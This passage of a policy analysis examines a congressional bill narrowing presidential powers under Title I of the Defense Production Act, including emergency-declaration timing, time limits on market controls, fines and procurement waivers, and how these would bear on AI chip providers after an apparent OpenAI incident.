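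The paperwork for a new declaration would take about a day, and officials could write the order at the same time. Deciding whether to declare an emergency could take much longer. Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on March 13, 2020, 42 days after HHS declared a public health emergency. The same delay after OpenAI's conclusion on July 20 would have put the declaration on August 31, by which time OpenAI had published its findings and restarted its largest training run.

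A President might be especially hesitant to declare an emergency over an AI incident, because the declaration could frighten investors and the public before anyone knew how serious the incident was. The requirement to declare an emergency is meant to cause that hesitation, since it makes the President take public responsibility before controlling a civilian market.

Several smaller changes in the bill would matter too:

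- The President could use Title I only where "necessary" for national defense, not where "necessary or appropriate". A provider could then ask why an agency needed a rating for chips that were available to rent.
- Control of general distribution could last no more than a year, plus up to 180 days if the President reported to Congress that the extension was essential. FEMA's export rule lasted almost 15 months, so it would have needed one extension.
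- The maximum fine would rise to $100,000, as FEMA proposed in 2024.
- Agencies could waive or revise their rules to speed up purchases of critical technologies.

The waiver could matter most to AI companies if AI chips or models counted as critical technologies. Commerce might use it to shorten the deadline for answering an order, or to remove the exception that lets a developer keep chips it uses only for itself. The bill would limit when the President can control a market but loosen the rules that protect individual suppliers.

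The bill will expire with the current Congress on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Three Republicans and two Democrats sponsored it, so it could return in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.
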